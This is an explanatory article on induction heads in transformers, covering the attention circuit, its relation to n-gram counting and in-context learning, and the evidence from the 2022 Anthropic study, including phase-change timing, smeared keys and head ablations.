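# Induction heads and in-context learning: the 2022 finding and its extension to n-grams and random sequences

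## What do in-context learning, attention and n-gram prediction mean?

An induction head is a small circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out one computation, inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. When the current word has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit finds that earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues hypothesized in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such circuits might produce most in-context learning in large models too. In-context learning means predicting better by using information in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the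 numbers that training adjusts. Other researchers have since tested the hypothesis in larger models, extended the circuit to heads that match several preceding words, and studied it on random sequences, where they can compare a model's output with the best possible prediction.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some experiments, symbols such as A and B. After each token, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights over many sequences so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

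Loss measures how bad a prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss at that position is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 1/2 and 2.30 nats for 1/10. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position. Because the scale is logarithmic, a given drop in loss always multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor. A drop of 0.1 nats multiplies it by about 1.105, whether it started at 0.01 or 0.5. Researchers usually average the loss over a whole text, but Kaplan and colleagues sometimes reported it for specific positions, which lets readers check whether prediction improves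 as a text goes on.

### What a transformer does with a prompt

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, used vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, say there are usually 12 to 96 or more. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward network, which most of the literature calls an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last block, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

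Each block reads the vector it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because a component in layer 1 can write information to it that a component in layer 2 or layer 20 can read. Induction heads depend on passing information between layers in this way.

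The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the model uses from earlier in the prompt must pass through attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads (eight in the original transformer), and each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others.

A head first multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information to search for from the current position. The key represents what a search can match at a position, and the value is the content the head passes on if the search finds a match. The head then does the following for the current position.

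1. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every position up to and including the current one. Later positions are off limits.
2. It divides each result by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the numbers moderate. These are the scores.
3. It applies softmax: raise e to each score, then divide by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a final matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

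Take a prompt of three tokens, keys with four entries, and the query (2, 2, 0, 0) at the third token.

| Position | Key | Dot product | Score (÷ 2) | e to the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (8.44, 1.14), which is mostly the content of position 1 with a little of position 2. If all the scores were multiplied by ten, position 1 would get nearly all the weight, and the head would copy from that position alone. If two positions tied for the highest score, far above the rest, the head would return the average of their values. Softmax can therefore produce anything from a copy of one earlier token to an average over many, which is close to a frequency count.

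Queries and keys determine where an attention head reads from, while the values and the final matrix determine what information it carries. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two computations are separable, so researchers can examine each on its own.

### Two things that go by the name of in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The paper tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100 (such as English sentences with their French translations), followed by one unfinished case for the model to complete. Performance is measured by accuracy on the chosen task. On the TriviaQA quiz benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2%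 with several, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns the task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

Olsson and colleagues use the phrase "in-context learning" differently. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they look at how loss falls at later positions in ordinary text, and their in-context learning score compares the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The score does not require choosing a task but, as they acknowledge, it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A recurring surname, the topic of an article and the layout of a computer program all help a model predict later tokens, and the score combines their effects.

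In one sense, falling loss is expected. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out that if the statistics of a source do not change over time, uncertainty about the next token cannot grow as more of the past becomes available. Any well-trained predictor of such data, transformer or not, must therefore tend to do at least as well late in a sequence as early on. The argument does not identify which components of a model produce this effect.

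A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. It might become very good at repeating names from earlier in a document, which lowers its late-position loss, but still fail to infer a translation task from ten examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured both quantities in 12 language models and found that they respond to different attention heads. They propose calling the Olsson measure "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks. Much of the literature does not follow this convention. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, for instance, treat few-shot learning as only a special case of in-context learning in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Studies can therefore disagree about whether induction heads drive in-context learning or hardly matter for it, and still be right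 about what they each measured.

### Predicting by counting

Long before transformers, people built language models by counting words. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the bigram model as its basic case. This model estimates the probability of word b after word a by dividing the number of times the pair "a b" occurs by the number of times a occurs. In a set of restaurant queries from Berkeley, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimate for "want" after "i" is 0.33. A unigram model ignores context and uses only each word's frequency. A trigram model conditions on the two preceding words, and in general an n-gram model conditions on the preceding n−1.

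Using more context makes predictions more precise, but longer word sequences appear less often in the data. Jurafsky and Martin chose eight words because they go together, yet most pairs of these words never occur in the restaurant queries, so plain counting gives those pairs a probability of zero. The traditional remedy is smoothing, which adjusts the counts so that rare or unseen continuations still get sensible probabilities.

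Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer with no layers can do no better than a bigram model, because it cannot move information from earlier positions to the current one. It learns bigram statistics from the training data and stores them in its weights. An induction head instead uses statistics from the current prompt, including pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

### Markov chains and order

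A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, one row per current state. Here is a chain with two states:

| | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| Now in A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Now in B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Over a long run, this chain spends five sixths of its time in A. A unigram predictor based on this frequency assigns A a probability of 0.83 at every step, and its average loss is 0.45 nats. A bigram predictor that uses the transition matrix assigns A a probability of 0.9 after an A and 0.5 after a B, and its average loss is 0.39 nats. No predictor can achieve a lower average loss, because the states before the current one add no information about the next.

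Now suppose that the predictor does not know the matrix and has only the prompt A A A A B B A A A A. Leaving out the final A, whose successor is still to come, there are seven As, and another A follows six of them. Counting gives 6/7, or 0.86, as the probability that the next token is A, which is not far from the true 0.9. With a longer prompt the estimate settles down and the loss keeps falling. (The best possible predictor would also take account of which matrices are likely in the first place.)

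In Markov chain experiments, the training data determines whether a model has to learn the transitions from the prompt. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on a single fixed chain that never produces two 1s in a row. Once a model has learned such a chain in its weights, its loss reaches its minimum after one observed token, and it has nothing more to learn from the prompt. Edelman and colleagues instead generate every training sequence from a different, randomly drawn transition matrix. Memorising any one matrix helps little, so to do well a model has to estimate the transitions from the prompt.

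The order of a process is the number of preceding tokens the next one depends on. Independent draws, such as tosses of a biased coin, have order 0, and the chain above has order 1. A chain of order 2 needs a row for each pair of preceding tokens, so two states need four rows and a vocabulary of 50,257 needs over 2.5 billion.

Papers in this field number n-grams inconsistently, so it is easy to be off by one. Edelman and colleagues follow the textbook convention, in which n includes the token being predicted. An order-1 predictor therefore uses bigram, or 2-gram, statistics. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) calls the same predictor a "conditional 1-gram" model, because the number counts only the tokens the predictor looks back at. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) also number n-grams this way. *In-Context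 Language Learning* (2024) uses both conventions, since its n-gram models use n−1 preceding symbols but a head that matches a "2-gram" matches two.

| Order | Preceding tokens used | Textbook name | "Conditional k-gram" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bigram (2-gram) | 1-gram |
| 2 | 2 | trigram (3-gram) | 2-gram |
| 3 | 3 | 4-gram | 3-gram |

### How anyone knows what a head does

The evidence for claims about circuits varies widely in strength. The easiest kind to get is co-occurrence, where induction heads appear and some ability improves at the same point in training. The heads may produce the ability, but the evidence fits equally well with a third change producing both. Attention patterns have a similar weakness. *In-Context Language Learning* shows a head attending to just the positions that an n-gram counter would need, with the caveat that this pattern is compatible with counting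 but does not establish it.

Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence than observing it. The standard intervention is ablation, in which a researcher disables a component, runs the model again and measures what it can no longer do. Setting a head's output to zero can feed later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, and the damage may then come more from the unusual input than from the loss of the head. Yin and Steinhardt therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. A head may also do two jobs, in which case removing it gives little evidence about which one mattered. To address this, they spare the heads that score highly on the rival mechanism and check whether the effect persists. Even a clean ablation shows only that the model relies on a component for the behaviour under test. It does not identify the algorithm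 that the component runs.

Reading a model's weights can reveal the algorithm itself. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of small models to work out which tokens each head attends to and which outputs it then promotes. This worked for models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they call their limited progress on MLPs a major weakness. Weight-reading and ablation complement each other, and the case for induction heads is strongest in the small attention-only models where researchers have done both.

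Edelman and colleagues prove by construction that a transformer with two attention layers and one head in each can compute the bigram statistics of its prompt. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones, so they also inspected the attention patterns of their trained models and found that these came to resemble the construction. Those models had two layers and were trained mostly on sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. Showing that a language model trained on internet text does the same would require separate evidence.

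## How does an induction head work?

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads by analyzing a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. They measured how strongly each second-layer head read from the output of each first-layer head, and found no substantial connection for most heads. The exceptions were the induction heads, a few second-layer heads that read heavily from one first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token. A bug affected the original measurement. The corrected version still shows the connection to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

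### The circuit on one prompt

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". OpenAI's GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into two tokens, "N" and "athan". Given "N" alone, it predicts common continuations it learned in training, such as "athan" and "ancy". Given the whole prompt, it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". The simplest circuit that could produce this change has two heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before.

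| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | none |
| 2 | athan | "N came before" |
| 3 | and | "athan came before" |
| 4 | Mary | "and came before" |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 10 | N | "the full stop came before" |

The circuit then works as follows.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds a vector encoding the token there. Position 2 now carries both its own token, "athan", and the record that "N" came before.
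2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at position 10 from the current token, "N".
3. It computes its keys from the records. The key at position 2 encodes "N", so it matches the query. Position 1 does not match, even though its token is "N", because its record does not contain "N".
4. The head therefore puts most of its attention on position 2. The value there encodes the position's own token, and the head's output raises the score of "athan".

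The keys are in effect shifted by one position, so a search for the current token leads to the token that followed it earlier in the text. This works for any pair of tokens, and Elhage and colleagues tested it by giving their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English is no help there, but the induction heads still attended to the correct tokens. When the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

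The previous-token head has to record the preceding token in a form that differs from that token's usual vector. If it added the usual vector for "N" to the vector for "athan", the sum would be the same as for an "N" preceded by "athan", and later layers could not distinguish the two. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), which builds the circuit explicitly with one head in each layer, the first head transforms the token's vector before writing it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, found the same arrangement in trained two-layer models, in a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The previous-token head moved the information into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's query and key matrices translated it back.

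The matching key's score must also exceed the others by a wide enough margin. If one key scores s higher than all the others in a prompt of n positions, softmax gives it a weight of e^s / (e^s + n − 1). A margin of 8 gives a weight of 0.997 over 10 positions but only 0.59 over 2,048. A margin of 12 raises the weight over 2,048 positions to 0.99. The margin needed for a given weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

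### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues call the two parts of a head the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it copies. The QK circuit depends only on W_QK, the product of the query and key matrices, and the OV circuit only on W_OV, the product of the value and output matrices. Their separation can be seen by running an attention-only model once, saving all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights held fixed. The output is then a linear function of the tokens, apart from a normalisation step.

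In the induction circuit, the QK part of the second head depends on the OV part of the first. Write e(t) for the vector of token t, and P for the matrix by which the previous-token head transforms what it copies. Leaving out the other heads, position j holds e(t_j) + P e(t_{j−1}) when the second layer reads it. If the query comes from the current token t_i alone, the attention score before scaling is

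e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK e(t_j) + e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK P e(t_{j−1}).

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at position j, which a head in a one-layer model can also do. The right-hand term compares the current token with the one *before* position j. In an induction head, this term must be large when those two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the keys of one head depend on the output of another. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. They found no significant V-composition in their two-layer model, and removing its effects hardly changed the loss.

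One can test whether a head copies by multiplying its OV matrix by the model's input and output matrices. The resulting table shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise the table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue here means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the scores of that same mixture. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive ones is a sign of copying. To measure this excess, they divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive and about 0 if they balance.

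The test is good evidence of copying, though it falls short of proof. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this table:

| | Attend to A | Attend to B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on score of A | −1 | 2 |
| Effect on score of B | −3 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A lowers A's score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible, but found that the statistic agreed with other measures and with what they saw when they inspected the matrices by hand.

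A head can copy without being an induction head. In a one-layer model, where no induction heads form, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by this test. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied the same statistic to the matrix in the right-hand term of the score, where positive eigenvalues mean that a token tends to match itself. All the induction heads in the two-layer model scored near the maximum on both tests.

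This reasoning risks being circular, because the researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They reply that strong composition need not have had positive eigenvalues. That reply still holds despite the bug. The faulty measure responded especially strongly to the kind of composition that induction heads use, but it measured only the size of a matrix, which is the same whether its eigenvalues are positive or negative.

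### A second route, through positions

A model can also find the earlier "N" directly and then move one position forward. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. A head in an earlier layer attends from position 10 to the previous "N" at position 1 and copies that token's *position* into the residual stream at position 10. The induction head then turns "position 1" into "position 2" in its query, attends there and copies "athan". This is Q-composition, since the output of the earlier head goes into the query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets the two routes side by side, and on the Nathan prompt they compare like this:

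| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends | from "athan" to the "N" before it | from the last "N" to the first "N" |
| Earlier head copies | the token "N" | the position, 1 |
| Induction head matches | current "N" with the record "N came before" | position 1, moved forward by one, with position 2 |
| Induction head copies | "athan" | "athan" |

If the model encodes positions as sine and cosine waves, a single matrix can shift any position forward by one, because the shift is the same rotation everywhere in the text.

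Only models that keep positional information in the residual stream can form induction heads through Q-composition. The Anthropic models add this information just before computing queries and keys, so a head can use it to decide where to attend but cannot pass it on to a later head. Rotary position embeddings have the same effect. The tutorial *Induction heads* adds that Q-composition versions seem to form less easily, though much of this depends on the architecture.

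GPT-2 may use parts of both routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 handles sentences that repeat a name. Two heads attended from the second occurrence of the name to the first, and the researchers hypothesised that these heads copy that earlier position. Two others attended to the token after the first occurrence and relied on previous-token heads through K-composition. The researchers say they did not run some of the checks that would fully confirm these roles.

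### Defining induction heads by what they do

Reading weights becomes much harder in models with MLPs and many layers. For their 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues therefore adopted a definition that requires only running the model. An induction head is a head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
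- **Copying:** its output raises the score of the token it attends to.

The test uses random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head could pass by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next, even if that word didn't follow the current word the last time it appeared.

To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after its earlier copies. The paper's examples make this direction clear, though some of its wording suggests the tokens before the copies. For copying, they take another 25 random tokens and calculate how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for each one. They then find the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token and rescale it to run from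 −1 to 1. Both the prefix-matching and copying scores are averages over ten examples.

In small attention-only models, the scores correlate well with the eigenvalue tests. No comparable check exists for the larger models with MLPs, where the definition is mostly used. The definition also has no sharp cutoff. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues classify one head with a copying score of 0.89 and another with a score of 0.20 as induction heads. They think the second head passes its output to later layers for further processing.

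The definition is practical because anyone can apply it to any model whose internals they can inspect. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used it to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. In Anthropic's models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads formed before the halfway point.

### How much the simple mechanism explains

A head that meets the definition might use K-composition, Q-composition or something more complicated. Redwood Research tested the simple K-composition account in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing replaces every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

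The team looked only at predictions following tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The team asked how much of this 0.053 increase the simple account could recover.

| What the simple account says | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the token itself | 90% |
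| Keys come only from the previous-token head's record | 79% |
| Queries come only from the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The account does worst on the queries, partly for a reason that has little to do with the algorithm. Several first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token or to copies of it, which changes its vector in a predictable way. The induction heads have learned to work with the changed vector, but the simple account removes the change. Allowing for the typical behaviour of all first-layer heads raised the recovered share to 62%. Letting queries and keys also draw on the two tokens before the current one raised it to 76%, which fits with heads that match more than one token. Then treating three of the first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token raised it to 86%.

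Scherlis's replication found that the simple account describes the previous-token head almost exactly but leaves out some of the information the induction head uses. He replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with idealised ones and compared the increase in loss with that from removing the head. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. Making the induction head attend to exact single-token matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered only about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. Both tests used small models, and the mechanism in large ones could differ more from the simple account.

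### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, position 2 of the Nathan prompt contains "athan" and nothing else about the text. A head computes its attention score from the current token, the token at the other position and the two positions. None of these shows that "N" came before "athan", so the head cannot use that fact to pick out position 2. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the second occurrence of a token and the token it should retrieve initially share no information. That study trained a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs on a task of this kind, and found that MLPs were neither necessary nor useful for it. Earlier, Olsson and colleagues (2022) removed the obstacle in one-layer models by letting each key mix in the key of the previous position, and those models improved at in-context learning.

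One-layer models have a cruder substitute. A head can learn from training data that "athan" often follows "N", and then attend from "N" to any earlier "athan". Elhage and colleagues found many such heads, including some that complete a split name such as "R" + "alph" when "Ralph" has appeared earlier as a single token. They call these patterns skip-trigrams because they involve an earlier token, the current one and the next. A head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also wrongly raise that of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict. Skip-trigrams also don't help with pairs that never appeared in the training data.

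Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if its size grows with the length of the sequence. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision does this correctly for all sequences of length n, then h × m × p must be at least proportional to n, even if there are only three different tokens.

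The proof uses a communication game. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name her i-th bit. Because she does not know i, her message has to be at least k bits long. Sanford and colleagues show that a small one-layer transformer that could solve the induction task would let Alice send fewer than k bits.

Alice and Bob write down a sequence in which each of her bits follows a marker. Bob's marker is "?" in front of the i-th bit and 0 everywhere else, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the sequence is

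0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier "?" is 0, Alice's second bit. A transformer that solves the induction task therefore gives Bob his answer at the last position.

Each head's output at the final "?" is a weighted average over all positions, which splits into a part from Alice's bits and a part from Bob's markers. Alice can compute her part without knowing i, because the score of each of her positions depends only on the final "?", the bit at that position and the position itself. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Rounded to sufficient precision, her message has a length in bits proportional to m × p for each head, or h × m × p for all the heads. Bob combines this with his own part and runs the rest of the model. The bound follows because a valid message needs at least k bits, and k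 is (n − 1)/2.

The same argument fails with two layers because a previous-token head in the first layer copies Bob's markers into the positions of Alice's bits, so Alice can no longer calculate her part without knowing i. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of n, provided there are no more different tokens than positions. A one-layer model must be exponentially larger than this two-layer model.

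The theorem applies to one-layer models whose queries, keys and values are any functions of a token and its position. Any calculation can follow at each position after attention, so adding an MLP does not get around the bound. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that the induction task has several variants, and a head that averages over all earlier matches can give a different answer from one that takes the latest. The bound holds either way, because the final "?" in the proof has only one earlier match.

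The theorem, however, requires a correct answer for every possible sequence, and it describes how size must grow with length. It does not rule out a one-layer model that does well on ordinary text or on prompts of moderate length. Nor does it explain why Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models. Multiplying those models' twelve heads, vectors of 768 numbers and an assumed 16 bits of precision gives 147,456, far more than their context of 2,048 tokens. A model of that size might in principle collect enough of the text at the last position for a later calculation to find the match, but these models had no MLPs to do that calculation. Training is another obstacle. According to Sanford and colleagues, *Birth of a Transformer* had difficulty getting one-layer transformers to learn the task, while two-layer ones could learn it.

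## What did the 2022 study show, and how strongly?

Elhage and colleagues' work on two-layer models left open how much induction heads matter in the models people use. Copying exact tokens could hardly produce most in-context learning in large transformers, so Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis includes looser matching. If a text contains A followed by B, and later something similar to A, the head predicts something similar to B.

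"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments for the hypothesis that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning, and calls the evidence preliminary and indirect. It rates separately how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning and the claim that they contribute *most* of it. The second claim is stronger, because a head can help with some tokens and still account for only a small part of the total.

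### The models and the measurements

The study covers 34 models, each trained once. Most of them belong to three series.

| Series | Layers | MLPs | Snapshots per model | Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only | 1 to 6 | no | 200 | yes |
| Small with MLPs | 1 to 6 | yes | 200 | yes |
| Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 4 to 40 | yes | 14 or 15 | no |

The researchers also trained a second set of small models on books alone, and a few one- and two-layer models with a modified attention mechanism. They ran each snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and recorded the loss on every token. In the small models, they repeated the measurement with one attention head removed at a time, running more than 50,000 of these ablations in total.

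The researchers calculated the in-context learning score by subtracting the loss at token 50 from the loss at token 500. The score is negative when prediction improves, but they usually report the improvement as a positive number. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The first 50 tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and the type of document, and token 500 is near the end of the passage.

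### An abrupt change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the score stays below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It reaches roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stays there for the rest of training. The model typically gives the correct token 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 when the score is 0.15 nats, and 1.49 times as much when it is 0.4 nats.

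In the same period, some heads' prefix-matching scores also jump from near zero to high values. The loss curve shows a small bump, where the loss falls faster than it did just before or does just after. Olsson and colleagues also tracked how each model's losses on 10,000 separate tokens moved during training, and reduced these to the two dimensions that varied most. Each model's path through these two dimensions turns sharply in the same window. They call this event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. One-layer models don't go through it. They form no induction heads, their loss curve has no bump, and their in-context learning never develops much.

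They then looked at which predictions had changed, using the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Most of the changes involved repeated text. After the phase change, a model was much better at predicting "leys" as the last piece of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". An induction head would make exactly this mistake, which a general improvement in the model would not explain. This is only one paragraph, and the researchers offer it as an illustration.

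The shared timing is the only evidence in the study that covers models of every size equally. It is correlational, and some details make it weaker than it first appears.

The timing of the phase change is uncertain. The main text puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the description of the small models puts theirs at about 1 to 3 billion. The researchers state that the window does not match any scheduled change in the training settings. Yet in the small models the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier window. Weight decay dropped at about 5 billion tokens, after the small models' phase change.

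Olsson and colleagues saved few snapshots of the large models, at intervals that doubled each time. For the four smaller full-scale models, the snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two curves that both rise between 2.1 and 8.6 billion tokens will look simultaneous even if one rose well before the other. The small models, with a snapshot every 50 training steps, provide a much better test of timing.

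The models also had a lot in common. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the time at which induction heads start to form depends on the batch size (the number of sequences used in each update) and the context length, but not detectably on the size of the model. For a batch of B sequences of C tokens each, their fitted formula puts the start at

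e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 training tokens.

The formula's predictions correlated with the observed values at r = 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The Anthropic models started out with about a million tokens per update (128 sequences of 8,192 tokens). For those settings, the formula predicts the first upturn in prefix matching after roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before either of the windows in the 2022 paper. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the formula marks only that first upturn. Aoyama and colleagues also did not test contexts as long as 8,192 tokens. If they are right that model size makes no difference, similar training settings should produce similar timing in small and large Anthropic models, so seeing that timing again in a larger model adds little evidence that the heads cause the improvement in in-context learning.

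Even if induction heads formed exactly when in-context learning improved, the cause would remain uncertain, because something else that forms at the same time could produce part of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore do not credit induction heads with all of the in-context learning that appears during the window, which is over 75% of the final amount. (A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats would be only 62% of the total, so the 75% figure implies a starting point of 0.1 nats or less.) *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) addresses the separate question of why the change is abrupt, and explains it with three interacting subcircuits.

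### Smeared keys

Besides observing models, the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, and checked whether the improvement in in-context learning shifted too.

A one-layer model cannot normally form an induction head because the key at each position contains nothing about the token before it. The modification, which they call smeared keys, mixes in the key of the previous position. For head h at position j, the new key is

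new k_j = σ(α_h) × k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) × k_{j−1}.

α_h is a number the model learns for each head, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If σ(α_h) is 1, the head works as usual, and if it is 0, the head uses only the previous position's key. At 0.5, the two keys count equally. The first position keeps its ordinary key because nothing comes before it.

In the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the key for "athan" at position 2 now includes the key for "N", so a query from the final "N" can match position 2. The values are not smeared, so the head still copies "athan" from that position. One head in one layer can now do what previously took two heads in two layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that small one-layer models cannot do the induction task, but their proof assumes that each key depends on a single token and its position, so it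 does not cover this architecture.

Olsson and colleagues worked out in advance what each hypothesis predicted. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If they are one of several major sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, while ordinary one-layer models trained in the same way did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

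This is better evidence than timing alone, because when the researchers moved one change, the other moved with it. It also rules out the idea that in-context learning simply needs a deeper network. But smeared keys give a head general access to the preceding token, and the head might use that information for more than induction. The paper also mentions earlier in-context learning in "two-layer and larger models", but its description of the experiment lists only one- and two-layer models. The researchers conclude only that the experiment suggests induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have others. The experiment also doesn't exclude the possibility that a model comes to rely on a different mechanism later in training.

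### Removing heads from small models

The study's strongest evidence comes from ablation, in which the researchers removed one head at a time from the small models and measured how the in-context learning score changed.

The 2022 study's main method was pattern-preserving ablation. The researchers first ran the intact model and saved every head's attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every head forced to use its saved weights. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions as before, and only the content passing through the network changes. This isolates what an induction head itself contributes to the prediction, but it hides the contribution of the previous-token head that determines where the induction head attends. When that previous-token head is removed, the induction head still attends to the right place. The researchers also ran full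 ablations, in which attention weights could change.

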